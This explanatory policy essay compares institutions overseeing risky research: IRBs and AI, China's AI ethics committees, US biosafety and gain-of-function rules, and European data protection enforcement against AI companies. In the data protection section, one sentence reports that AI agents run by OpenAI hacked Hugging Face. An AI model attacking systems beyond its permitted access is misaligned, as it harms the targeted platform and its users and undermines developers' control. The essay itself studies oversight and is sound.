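Many hospitals and universities use IRBs to review AI because the boards already exist and researchers know how to work with them. In *Governing AI-driven health research*, Friesen, Douglas-Jones and colleagues (2021) examine whether the boards can do this work. They recommend using risk and uncertainty to decide which projects need review, rather than whether a project counts as research. They also want boards to have clear authority over approval and to make their decisions transparently. Phoebe Friesen told Relias Media that this matters especially for technology companies' own boards, many of which are advisory, internal and hidden from the public.

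Some improvements do not need a change in the law. The *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025) gives boards questions to ask about a study. The MRCT Center, a clinical research centre, produced it with the commercial review company WCG and a task force that included staff from Microsoft and Google DeepMind. Reviewers first ask whether the activity is research and whether it involves human participants. They then ask what the AI is for, how its makers have validated it, and whether anyone has analysed its risks. The questions change as a system moves from early development to testing and then to use with patients.

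A board with no AI specialist could use the toolkit to notice missing evidence in a proposal. But the toolkit keeps the legal limits on review, so the review of a project with no human participants usually ends at the second question. The toolkit also warns that boards may not get complete information about proprietary systems, and it recommends seeking outside advice on unfamiliar problems.

Oxford University considered the same choice for its own ethics committees. At a half-day workshop in March 2024, committee members and researchers generally agreed that the existing structures were a good basis for reviewing AI research. *Ethics Review of AI research* (Kerasidou, Melham and colleagues, 2025) lists their suggestions, including a panel of specialists for committees to consult, faster reviews, and repeat checks when a project changes its AI methods. Some participants feared that committees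 would be too strict with any proposal that mentioned AI. The participants knew the system well, but many were AI researchers who would have to go through any new review.

The first argument against relying on IRBs is that they may lack the expertise to review AI research. Brian Jackson, a pathologist at the University of Utah, told Relias Media that researchers and board members may not know which questions to ask about a system whose workings are hidden. He suggested recruiting computer scientists from their own campus. That would help, though the recruits would probably be volunteers too, and they would still depend on the vendor for information.

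The problem in Jackson's other example is harder to fix with better reviewers. An algorithm that many hospitals used to find patients with complex needs underestimated the needs of Black patients. Hospitals had adopted it to manage care, not to do research, so no IRB reviewed it. Friesen's risk-based trigger could bring such a tool under review, but only if regulators changed the rules. It would also add many new cases to the workload of boards whose effectiveness nobody has measured.

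The restriction on long-range effects also has a reasonable defence. A board that could weigh every future use of a finding could block a study of policing or immigration because its members disliked the policies the study might support. Stanford's approach reduces that danger by asking researchers to plan for foreseeable misuse, and leaves the IRB's task unchanged.

Adapting IRBs therefore makes most sense for AI experiments on patients or volunteers, because the boards already exist to protect research participants. It helps much less with models that developers train on public data and release widely.

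### China's ethics committees

China has given its committees a much wider remit. The *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews*, issued in 2023 and translated by the American research centre CSET, require every organisation doing potentially problematic research to set up an ethics review committee. These committees must review AI models that can manipulate public opinion and highly autonomous systems that could endanger life, among other topics.

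In early April 2026, ten Chinese government bodies published more detailed measures for AI, which took effect immediately on a trial basis. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* provides an unofficial translation. Universities, research institutes, medical institutions and companies that work on AI must set up AI ethics committees, with members who understand the technology, its applications, ethics and law. If an organisation has no adequate committee, its researchers must apply to an outside service centre.

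The review covers work that may pose risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development, so a project can require review even if it has no human subjects. Committees must consider a project's social value as well as bias, privacy and whether users can control the system. They normally have 30 days to approve a project, require changes or reject it. They must usually check approved work at least once a year, and can suspend or end it.

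Three kinds of development need a second review by outside experts:

- systems combining humans and machines that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- models and applications that can influence public opinion or mobilise people
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations involving safety or health risks

The government organises this second, expert review, and committees must check these projects about every six months. Developers may skip the expert review if another approval or registration process, such as the one for generative AI, already includes ethical requirements. This exemption avoids duplicate work, but it could leave some of the most widely used models without expert review.

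These measures cover private companies and social effects, both of which the Common Rule largely leaves out. They are weaker on independence, because a company still appoints and funds the people who judge its projects, even though the measures call for committees to work independently. State supervision also serves the state's own purposes. CSET, which translated an earlier draft as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, says that the draft would require reviewers to confirm that a technology did not undermine the social order led by the Communist Party. A committee with that task might stop a useful tool for political debate as well as a manipulative chatbot.

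The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology began a pilot on 9 May 2026 to work out how the reviews should operate. According to SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review*, the pilot will set up professional review institutions, develop more than five standards and build a database of risk cases. The legal duty to have a committee therefore came before much of the shared expertise the committees will need.

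## Biosafety committees and dangerous pathogen research, 2001 to 2026

In the autumn of 2001, someone posted anthrax spores to American news organisations and senators, and five people died. According to Undark, the culprit was almost certainly a federal laboratory worker with access to the bacteria. Universities already had institutional biosafety committees (IBCs) to prevent accidents with engineered DNA. After the attacks, scientists and officials wanted these committees to consider deliberate misuse as well.

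The committees also had more dangerous work to review. The Bush administration and Congress spent billions of dollars preparing for bioterrorism, and laboratories that studied dangerous pathogens multiplied. *Biosafety Committees Come Under Scrutiny* (Field 2005) reported that Tulane University in New Orleans had one high-security laboratory and was building three more.

### Why misuse needs different expertise

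IBC members judge the risk of an accident by looking at the microbe, the laboratory and the researcher's training. They can inspect the room, ask what happens if someone drops a flask, and require stronger containment if they are worried.

Containment does little to prevent misuse when the danger lies in the results. An attacker can read a paper on how a virus escapes a vaccine as easily as a vaccine developer can. Reviewers have to estimate who might want to use the method, how much skill it would take and whether the information is already public. Microbiologists can judge the skill involved, but they rarely know what terrorist groups or foreign weapons programmes are trying to do, and much of that information is secret.

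Specialists call this dual-use research, because the same knowledge can help or harm. In a 2004 report, a National Research Council committee proposed that the NIH's existing review system, starting with the local IBCs, also cover seven kinds of worrying experiment. The main attraction was that the committees already existed. Rainer and Cook (2016), in *Overcoming regulatory gaps in biological materials oversight by enhancing IBC protocol review*, note that most research organisations likewise give their IBC extra duties to make use of a standing body with significant expertise. The committees' expertise was mostly in keeping microbes inside laboratories.

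### How well the committees worked

In 2004 Edward Hammond, who ran a bioweapons watchdog called the Sunshine Project, faxed 390 institutional biosafety committees to ask for their minutes. The NIH requires committees to keep detailed minutes and supply them on request. Many universities refused, and some did not seem to have an active committee. Hammond told Undark that Utah State University, a centre of research on potential weapons agents, had no record of its committee ever meeting.

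Biosafety professionals who disliked Hammond's manner told Undark that he had found real problems. He was, however, a campaigner recalling events from years before, and a university that withholds its minutes may still have a committee that meets. Other researchers surveyed hundreds of IBCs in 2002, 2007 and 2010, and their results also indicated problems. Many of the committees that answered were not training their members properly. Many also allowed projects to go ahead without input from the full committee, a practice called expedited review that the NIH prohibited. In 2010 nearly 30 institutions said they had no formal process to ensure that experiments needing review received it.

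The committees were reporting their own violations and had little reason to exaggerate them. The surveys can't show how well the committees that didn't respond were doing. The failures also differ in seriousness. Quick approval of a routine experiment may do no harm, and the NIH now proposes to allow it, but an experiment that never reaches the committee gets no local biosafety review.

The NIH sometimes stepped in. In 2007, for example, it decided that Virginia Tech's IBC was not working properly and made the members re-evaluate all the relevant research on campus. But the NIH does not audit committees, so it cannot say how many work well.

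The best defence of IBCs comes from people who have served on them. Zach Adelman, an insect geneticist, joined the Virginia Tech committee in 2007 and later became its chair. He assigned each research plan, 50 to 100 pages long, to members with relevant experience, and sought it at another institution if nobody on campus had any. Some researchers were used to rubber-stamping and resented the change. Adelman was telling senior researchers that their plans were not good enough while he needed senior colleagues' approval for tenure. He still concluded that an IBC can be effective if it has a committed chair and strong support from the university.

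Barbara Johnson, a biosafety consultant, told Undark that weak programmes are rare in her experience because a weak committee can cause an institution a lot of trouble. Richard Ebright, a Rutgers University molecular biologist and longtime critic of the system, says the Rutgers committee works well.

These accounts are consistent with the surveys if committees vary a lot. Outsiders had trouble telling the good committees from the bad. In autumn 2021 Undark asked eight institutions in the New York area for minutes, and none had sent any after six weeks. Four eventually did, and a fifth had its minutes ready after almost five months. NIH has since tightened the rule, and its *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* requires institutions to publish online the minutes of every IBC meeting held since 1 June 2025.

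Some institutions now hire a company to run their IBC. By 2022 three companies ran more than 1,000 committees between them. One, Clinical Biosafety Services, had 37 full-time employees and more than 500 committees, and charged about $6,000 a year. A company's experts see far more cases than the members of a small clinic's own committee would, but the company depends on fees from the organisations it reviews, as commercial IRBs do.

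### Four federal policies in twelve years

In 2011 two research teams, one in Wisconsin and one in Rotterdam, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Much of the later debate was about whether journals should publish the methods, rather than about containment. A federal advisory board on biosecurity first asked the journals to leave out key details, then supported publication after seeing revised papers in March 2012.

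The government issued its first policy on dual-use research that month. It told federal agencies to check their own projects for seven kinds of experiment with 15 pathogens and toxins. A 2014 policy required universities to have an institutional review entity (IRE) for such work, which could be their IBC.

In October 2014 the White House paused funding for some gain-of-function research (experiments that give a microbe a new or stronger property) on influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. Guidance in 2017 replaced the pause with a review inside the funding department for projects likely to create a more dangerous pandemic pathogen. The health department's panel reviewed only the few projects that funders referred to it.

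A 2024 policy combined the two systems and covered many more pathogens. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended dangerous gain-of-function research. The order called for a new policy within 120 days, but that policy took more than 14 months.

Universities had to keep adjusting their committees to these changes, and some relied on people they already had. UNT Health's *Institutional Review Entity Charter* (2026), written in January under the earlier rules, makes the Texas university's IRE a subset of its IBC. The IRE leaves out the community members that an IBC must include, so people from outside the university take no part in its most sensitive reviews.

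### The policy of July 2026

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and replaces all four earlier policies. It is dated 20 July. The White House released it on 28 July, according to Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026).

The ban covers research that meets two conditions. The research must aim at, achieve or carry a substantial risk of at least one of seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent more transmissible, weakening the protection from a vaccine or recreating an extinct pathogen. It must also be capable of causing serious harm to society, for example to public health, farming or the economy. The ban applies to any biological agent, while the earlier policies relied on lists of agents.

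Research that might meet the definition can still get federal money, after several steps:

1. The lead researcher states in writing whether the project might meet the definition, and a university official certifies the application.
2. If it might, the researcher and the university's IRE write an initial analysis of the risks and benefits.
3. If a federal agency is considering the project, they add a full assessment and a plan for keeping the work outside the banned category.
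4. A single review board for the whole government studies these documents and makes a recommendation, within 90 days if practicable.
5. The funding agency decides. If it funds the project, the IRE checks at least once a year that the researcher is following the plan.

The plan in step 3 has to include changes to the experiment that prevent a banned outcome. Better locks and air filters alone would not make a banned experiment eligible.

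The IRE needs at least five members who know enough life science to review the work and have no conflict of interest. Universities are encouraged, but not required, to include local residents and IBC members. No IRE member needs a background in security, but the national board must include expertise in law enforcement, national security and cybersecurity as well as biology, medicine and ethics. Intelligence agencies can also share information with the board.

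This division makes sense because a few dozen security specialists could serve one board but not hundreds of universities. Its weak point is the first step. The board reviews projects that researchers, universities or funding agencies have flagged, so it may never see one whose potential for misuse they did not recognise. The IRE also helps the researcher write the assessment it is supposed to check.

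Audits could catch some of the missed projects. Each year the board may randomly audit up to 25 percent of negative attestations, the statements in which researchers say that their project raises no such concern. This goes well beyond the NIH's practice with IBCs, but the policy sets no minimum. If researchers filed 10,000 negative attestations in a year, the board would have to audit about ten every working day to reach 25 percent. The policy does not mention a budget or permanent staff for the board.

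The penalties are heavier than before. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years. Funding agreements must also state that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay. The term comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover triple its losses from knowingly false claims.

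The board is less independent than its official name, the Independent Third-Party Review Body, suggests. The agencies that fund the research set it up, and its recommendations do not bind them. Still, a board that serves every agency has a smaller stake in any one grant than the agency that wants to award it.

### Designs on a computer and private laboratories

Purely computational research, including using software to design new biological agents, is banned only if it involves a country, institution or person on a federal list of concern. Review begins when a proposal includes plans to make the agent. The White House science office will convene a group of agencies to monitor the combination of AI and biology. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the administration's AI Action Plan had warned a year earlier that AI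 could help malicious actors make harmful pathogens.

This is a reasonable place to draw the line for accidents, since a computer file cannot infect a laboratory worker. The line is harder to defend for misuse, because anyone who obtains a dangerous design can try to build it elsewhere. They would probably need to order DNA, and another federal control applies at that step. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of federal notices, records that by 13 July 2027 recipients of federal funding must buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that follow a federal screening policy.

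Privately funded research is a larger gap. A university with federal life-science funding must evaluate all its life-science research and report any privately funded project of this kind once a year. A company with no federal funding is only encouraged to adopt similar checks. According to the policy, stopping all such research would take a new law.

### Complaints about the wording, and unfinished bodies

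A project counts as potentially dangerous if experts would expect a "non-trivial likelihood" of one of the listed outcomes, and reasonable experts could disagree about that. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Stanford University who has long wanted stricter controls, thinks the policy could turn out too loose or too strict, according to a Chinese report by 虎嗅网, *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, also quoted there, thinks the policy is meant to scare people away from all research on infectious disease.

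According to the same report, 40 projects suspended in 2025 will stay suspended for now. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports that other infectious disease experts worry the restrictions will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

The policy is also unclear about which institutions need an IRE. CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, notes that one passage requires an IRE only where research might meet the definition, while another requires one at every institution that receives federal life-science funding.

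The deadlines for the new system run from October 2026 to January 2027:

- 18 October 2026 for the national board
- 17 November 2026 for agencies' guidance to universities, although another passage allows until January
- 16 January 2027 for the universities' IREs

Some institutional review entities (IREs) already exist because earlier policies required them. The national board's deadline has passed, but by early December no announcement that it was operating had been widely reported. In early September the NIH was still pausing all potentially dangerous gain-of-function research until it had set its own requirements. Until agencies issue their guidance and the board exists, the suspension controls this research in place of the new reviewers.

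### A month later, a wider job for the IBCs

On 19 August 2026 the NIH published a draft biosafety policy to replace its Guidelines (full text in *Request for Comment*, 2026). The Guidelines apply to engineered genetic material, so an institutional biosafety committee (IBC) may have to review work with a harmless bacterium that has one added gene, but not work with a natural microbe that causes disease. The draft would extend IBC review to natural pathogens, toxins and prions (misfolded proteins that cause brain disease), and end it for modified plants.

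To make room for this, the draft would let one member or a small group approve lower-risk work, such as experiments with well-understood cell lines. The current rules do not allow delegated review (NIH, 2026). The draft would also let IBCs lower the containment level for moderately dangerous microbes without asking the NIH.

Institutions would need the NIH to approve their written assurance of compliance, which would be valid for up to four years. They would have to publish incident reports as well as minutes. They would also have to notify the NIH of any confirmed or suspected laboratory-acquired infection within 24 hours and submit a full report within 30 days. Institutions could report near misses confidentially to a new national data centre, and the NIH could not use those reports for enforcement unless someone had become infected or a biohazard had escaped. Pooling the reports could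 reveal patterns that no single committee would notice, as the shared database did for gene transfer trials.

The draft does not list audits of IBCs among the NIH's duties. It would give outsiders much more information, but it would still rely on someone to read that information and complain.

Comments closed on 19 October, and the policy would take effect six months after the NIH publishes a final version. Its success will depend largely on staff. Announcing the reform, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya (2025, in *NIH Launches Initiative to Modernize and Strengthen Biosafety Oversight*) called IBCs the front lines of biosafety and said university leaders could reassess whether IBCs were getting the same support as other committees. ABSA International went further in March 2026, asking for clear authority and clear expectations of funding, comparable to those for IRBs and animal research committees.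 One respondent to its surveys observed that nearly all the biosafety professionals at the NIH's consultations spoke for themselves, not their institutions, and took this as a sign that university leaders were not engaged.

The draft says institutions will need resources, but it promises only guidance and other supporting material. Even putting biosafety committees on a par with IRBs would be a modest improvement, because university IRBs rely mostly on volunteers.

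### Which task went where

Within a month, then, the same government created new bodies for one biological risk and extended old ones for another.

| | July policy | August draft |
|---|---|---|
| Main task | Stop research that makes biological agents more dangerous | Prevent laboratory accidents and infections |
| Local reviewer | IRE, which may share members with the IBC | IBC |
| Community members | Encouraged | At least two outsiders required |
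| National reviewer | New board for all agencies | NIH, for the riskiest work |
| Audits | Up to 25% of negative attestations a year | None listed |
| Penalty | Loss of federal funding, up to five years' ineligibility | Loss of NIH funding |
| Status, early December 2026 | Issued, national board not yet announced | Draft |

The IBCs received more of the kind of work they already did. A member who can assess the containment of an engineered virus can usually learn to assess a natural one. The case for a new board was stronger under the July policy, which required knowledge that most IBCs lack and a single standard across agencies.

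In practice the tasks overlap. A more transmissible flu virus is dangerous whether it escapes by accident or someone steals it, so a university that wanted to study one might need approval from its IBC as well as review by its IRE and the national board. On a small campus, the same few scientists could sit on both local committees.

### The case for a biosafety agency

Ebright thinks new committees and guidelines are not enough, and he wants binding biosafety law enforced by an independent federal agency other than the NIH. His main objection is that institutions judge their own research under a system that nobody monitors. Some biosafety professionals share part of this view. David Gillum, a former president of ABSA International, told Undark that many specialists in the field would agree that the NIH perhaps should not police itself.

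An agency created by law could also regulate private laboratories. The United States already does so for work with listed pathogens and toxins that could threaten public health or agriculture. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture require background checks and secure facilities for this work, regardless of who funds it. But biosafety staff complain of dealing with several agencies, and one respondent to the ABSA International surveys wanted a single government office for biosecurity.

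In Boston, an independent local regulator, the public health commission, must approve all work in the city's high-security laboratories, including those at Boston University. Kate Mellouk, a university official, told Undark that the process can slow research and does not necessarily make anyone safer. The commission replied that its inspections provide assurance that federal oversight alone cannot. Neither offered data on accidents, so the Boston case shows that an outside regulator can work alongside an IBC, but not that it reduces risk.

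A separate agency would need the technical expertise that the NIH already has. It could hire experienced staff, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did, but like the commission it might also attract complaints about excessive caution. It would still have to apply a definition, and moving the decision to another office will not help researchers if they can't tell what "non-trivial likelihood" means.

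The Risky Research Review Act, which Senator Rand Paul introduced in 2024 and again in 2025, takes a narrower approach than Ebright's. It would create an independent Life Sciences Research Security Board, and federal agencies could not fund high-risk life-science research without its approval. IBCs would continue their ordinary work, and the board would have no control over privately funded research.

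The bill's board would do much the same job as the July policy's board, but its decisions would bind the funding agencies, and only Congress could abolish it. A president can replace the July board by issuing another policy, which is how the 2024 system was replaced before most universities had much chance to use it.

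## Data protection authorities and AI in Europe, 2018 to 2026

Europe's data protection authorities (DPAs) can fine companies and ban data processing. Under the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, a fine can reach €20 million or 4 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Most of the committees in the earlier sections could advise researchers or put their grants at risk, but they could not fine a company.

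DPAs used these powers on AI companies before Europe had an AI law. When the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, DPAs asked for a large part in enforcing it, but most governments gave the leading role to other bodies.

### Why complaints come first

Anyone in the EU can complain to a data protection authority (DPA) about the use of their personal data, and the DPA must deal with the complaint within a reasonable time. The GDPR also gives DPAs the tasks of opening investigations on their own initiative, advising lawmakers and educating the public. DPAs are under more pressure to handle complaints than to start investigations, because a complainant can take a slow authority to court.

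Between June 2022 and June 2023, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) held 70 interviews with leaders and staff at all 27 national data protection authorities. Its *GDPR in practice* (2024) reports that governments raised budgets and staffing when the GDPR came in, but an overwhelming majority of interviewees said the workload had also grown significantly. Many authorities put complaints ahead of their other duties, and some could not open their own investigations into risky uses of data.

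Suppose, for example, that an authority has 30 investigators who each work 1,600 hours a year, and it receives 6,000 complaints a year that take four hours each. Complaints use half of its 48,000 hours. If complaints rise to 9,000 and the staff stays the same, they use three quarters of the hours, and the time left for everything else falls by half even though the authority has not changed its priorities.

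Interviewees said many of the complaints are petty or repetitive. DPAs group similar ones, use templates and automate some replies. These methods save time, but each authority has largely worked them out for itself and must still respond to complaints.

The interviewees also had trouble hiring people who understand technology. Private companies pay more, and in some countries DPAs must recruit through general civil service competitions, which tend to attract generalists. In many countries the organisations under investigation have no legal duty to cooperate, which makes technical skill more important.

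DPA staff have an obvious interest in saying that DPAs need more money, and FRA did not compare budgets or caseloads. But FRA had found similar gaps in resources in 2010 and 2014, and DPAs' duties have grown since then. Biber's argument about agencies with several goals fits well here, because complaints are easier to see and count than investigations that nobody opened.

### Italy blocks ChatGPT

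On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Italy's DPA, the Garante, opened a case after press reports about the bug, according to its later order, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). The Garante could act without a complaint, and ten days after the bug its president ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data immediately.

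The Garante then lifted the block on the condition that OpenAI bring ChatGPT into line with the GDPR, starting with a privacy policy (Chiara 2025). Within weeks the company published a privacy notice, let people keep their data out of training and introduced age checks, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

The investigation continued for another year and a half. In December 2024 the Garante announced a fine of €15 million, which Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) describes as the first under the GDPR for generative AI. It also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and websites. The law firm article ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) lists what the Garante thought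 OpenAI had done wrong:

- It trained its models on personal data without an adequate legal basis.
- Its privacy policy did not properly explain how it used people's data.
- It failed to notify the Garante of the March 2023 breach.
- It had no system for verifying users' ages.
- It did not run an information campaign that the Garante had ordered earlier.

OpenAI appealed on ten grounds. The Court of Rome suspended the order in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026, about three years after the bug.

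### Why the fine did not survive

The court considered only one of the ten grounds, whether Italy had the right to decide the case. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company that processes data across several EU countries answers mainly to the DPA in the country where it has its main establishment. OpenAI had no EU establishment when the bug occurred. It set up an Irish subsidiary four days later, and on 15 February 2024 the Irish DPA confirmed that this subsidiary counted as its EU establishment. The Garante decided on the fine nearly nine months after that.

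The Garante had seen the problem and tried to divide the case. When it announced the fine, it said it had sent Ireland the evidence on any violations that were still continuing (Garante Privacy, *Chatgpt, the italian data protection authority closes the preliminary investigation*, 2024). It kept the part of the case about violations it thought had ended before Ireland became responsible.

The judges rejected this division. They relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body in which the national DPAs sit together. Under that opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead authority when a company establishes itself in the EU. The court added that the Garante's approach would wrongly require a judge to decide what kind of violation had occurred before knowing who was allowed to decide it. The GDPR makes exceptions for urgent measures and purely local cases, but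 the court found that neither applied. It split the legal costs because the issue was new.

The judgment therefore leaves open whether OpenAI broke the law. ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish authority to take up the alleged violations. It also tells companies that the choice of an EU country, and the speed of getting recognised there, are now "a strategic lever for risk management". That is sensible advice for a client, but it reflects badly on the enforcement system. PPC Land's *How Europe’s AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) calls the problem a structural weakness that regulators and legal scholars have documented for years.

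The Garante lost because 27 authorities share one law, and the rule for dividing cases between them let the case move to another authority while it was under way. The Garante understood the product well enough to get it changed in a few weeks, so a lack of expertise does not explain the failure.

### Orders worked better than fines

DPAs in Spain, Poland, France and several German states also opened investigations into ChatGPT in 2023, and the EDPB set up a task force to coordinate them. By March 2026, none of these DPAs had published a final decision covering the period of ChatGPT's launch. The Cross-Border Data Forum's contributor remembers an official from one DPA saying, soon after the Italian fine, that its decision was ready and about to be published, but it never appeared.

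The same article argues that informal pressure and urgent orders achieved much more:

| Authority | What it did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, 2023 | Blocked ChatGPT | Privacy notice, training opt-out and age checks within weeks |
| Ireland, June 2024 | Pressed Meta over training on public Facebook and Instagram posts | Meta paused for nearly a year, then resumed with better notices, easier objections and technical safeguards |
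| Ireland, August 2024 | Asked the High Court to stop X using public posts to train its Grok chatbot | X agreed to stop permanently |
| Italy, from 2025 | Banned the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek | Ban still in force in March 2026 |

These are real changes to widely used products. The article says the companies would not have made any of their concessions voluntarily, which is hard to know because companies such as OpenAI also had commercial reasons to set up in Europe. But the timing in the Italian and Irish cases makes it likely that the regulators caused most of the changes in the table.

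An order to stop costs a company money from the first day, while companies can contest fines in court for years. A week before the ChatGPT ruling, a court in Luxembourg annulled a €746 million fine against Amazon. It largely agreed that Amazon had broken the law but faulted how the regulator set the penalty. The Garante has since fined Meta €805 million over Facebook. It also fined the company behind the companion chatbot Character.AI €158,000, according to Multiplayer.it's *Il Garante della Privacy multa Character.AI per violazioni nella protezione dei dati*.

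### What privacy law reaches

A data protection authority can act on AI only where personal data is involved, which covers a lot of ordinary harm but very little of the harm people fear most from frontier models.

| Problem | Can a DPA act? |
|---|---|
| A chatbot leaks users' conversations | Yes, as a data breach |
| A developer trains a model on people's posts | Yes, if it has no legal basis |
| A chatbot invents facts about a real person | Yes, because personal data must be accurate. People have complained about this in Poland and Austria |
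| A child uses a chatbot meant for adults | Partly, through rules on children's data |
| A model explains how to make a pathogen more dangerous | No, unless the answer or the training involved personal data |
| A developer uses a dangerous model only inside the company | Only to check the personal data in it |

In 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A data protection authority could ask whether the agents had reached anyone's personal data, but it would have little basis for asking why they attacked or how OpenAI had changed its tests afterwards. The European Commission, whose AI Office supervises general-purpose models, now asks about safety practices. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents occurred and what each company changed in response.

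A determined data protection authority could try to stretch its powers, as the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission did with civil rights law. It could ban the data processing behind a model that worried it for reasons unrelated to data protection. But it would have to defend the ban in court as a data protection measure, and a company could avoid the ban by removing the personal data while keeping the dangerous capability.

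### What the AI Act asks of each country

Under the AI Act, the Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. National authorities enforce most of the rules on AI systems, meaning the products people use, such as software that ranks job applicants.

At least for models, this split prevents a developer from changing its regulator by opening an office in another member state, the problem that defeated the Garante.

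The EU's AI Act relies on market surveillance authorities, a type of regulator borrowed from product safety. These authorities check goods already on sale, such as toys or machinery, and can have unsafe ones withdrawn. For AI systems, they can also obtain a developer's documents, data sets and source code, order corrections and impose fines, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*.

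Three articles of the Act set out who does this work:

- Article 70 told every member state to name at least one market surveillance authority by 2 August 2025, and at least one notifying authority, which approves the organisations that test high-risk systems before sale. States must give both adequate money, staff and equipment. A state with several market surveillance authorities must choose one as its single point of contact.
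- Article 74 covers how market surveillance works. For some sensitive uses of AI, including policing, border control and justice, the authority must be the DPA or a body that meets the same legal conditions.
- Article 77 lets bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as DPAs and equality bodies, see the documents that the Act requires for certain high-risk systems. They can also ask the market surveillance authority to test a system.

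The Act does not say how many people or how much money would be "adequate", and the GDPR has the same gap.

### Most countries missed the deadline

Only Denmark and Lithuania had legally designated their authorities by the deadline, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (Pinto, 2025). A week before the deadline, 13 of the 27 member states had not announced their choices, and 21 had not sent a law to parliament. In France, ministries and agencies reportedly spent months arguing over who would get which powers. Luxembourg's parliament was still examining its bill, and an early election had delayed Germany.

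Progress afterwards was slow. Marcelin's *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026) counted eight single points of contact on the Commission's list in March 2026, three of which were awaiting final national approval. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act, found in June that nine countries had designated both kinds of authority. Another 12 had a partial arrangement or a proposal, and six had neither. Techkoll's *Tysk lag om AI-förordningen gäller från 29 juli, Bundesnetzagentur får central roll* (2026) reports that Germany's law took effect on 29 July, which brings the number of countries with both kinds of authority to at least ten.

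These counts depend on what qualifies as a designation. The Future of Life Institute lists Denmark as complete because its law came into force on the deadline. But the Danish newspaper B.T. reported in August 2026 that the country had not yet named a national supervisor and that Danes had no route for complaints (*EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler*). The law may not cover every duty that has since taken effect.

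The delay mattered in practice because some of the rules already applied. The Act's bans on the most harmful uses of AI took effect in February 2025. In June 2026, six countries still had not appointed anyone to enforce them, and several more, including France and Sweden, had only proposed an authority.

### Who got the job

The EDPB recommended in July 2024 that countries choose their DPAs to supervise high-risk systems and serve as single points of contact. It argued that DPAs were already independent, knew the subject and had the necessary legal and technical skills. The French and Polish DPAs made similar arguments.

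Governments only partly followed this advice. The table sorts the lead authorities in the Future of Life Institute's list, with Germany's entry updated. An asterisk marks countries where part of the arrangement was still a proposal in June 2026.

| Lead authority | Member states |
|---|---|
| Telecoms or communications regulator | Cyprus, Czech Republic\*, Finland, Germany, Lithuania, Portugal\*, Romania\*, Slovenia, Sweden\* |
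| Digital or cybersecurity agency | Denmark, Italy, Malta, Netherlands\*, Slovakia\* |
| Consumer protection body | France\*, Latvia\* |
| Government minister | Hungary, Ireland |
| New AI body | Poland\*, Spain\* |
| DPA | Luxembourg\* |

Of the 21 countries that had made a choice, only Luxembourg put its data protection authority in charge. Belgium and Austria, which had not yet appointed an authority, were also expected to use telecoms or broadcasting regulators.

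Many DPAs did get a smaller role. Pinto examined 14 national designs that were public in July 2025 and found that nine named the DPA as one of the market surveillance authorities. The designs for the Czech Republic, Germany, Italy, Lithuania and Poland left it out. Two designs were weak evidence of what a government wanted, because the Bulgarian one came from a minor party and the German one predated the election. Germany later confirmed that it would leave its DPA out. France, which was not in the sample, gave its DPA responsibility for 15 areas of AI use.

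Pinto suggests that leaving DPAs out may reflect a lack of trust in them, and the German case supports this. According to the German DPAs, the government wrote in its draft that data protection authorities "focus primarily on the protection of fundamental rights", and presented their exclusion as a way to remove supposed barriers to innovation. The DPAs called the plan a "massive weakening of fundamental rights". The two sides disagreed about what an AI regulator should prioritize, not about the DPAs' competence.

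The Act leaves room for this disagreement. Mazur, Novelli and Choińska used enforcement data from across the EU to study whether DPAs should enforce the AI Act, and Pinto cites them for the point that states have a "significant degree of autonomy" in the matter. DPAs that a government leaves out of enforcement keep their GDPR powers, and they can use Article 77 of the AI Act to see what AI developers have documented.

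Most countries also spread the work across many bodies. *Ireland appoints 15 authorities to check on businesses’ AI Act compliance* (Kroet, 2025) reported that Ireland had named 15 existing bodies. Ireland also planned a new National AI Office to coordinate them. France proposed 17 bodies. In September 2026, *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) counted 72 bodies in 30 countries, three of them outside the EU, and classified two thirds of the national systems as shared between existing authorities. The categories are rough, since the Netherlands is classified as centralised although its draft law gives supervision to ten authorities.

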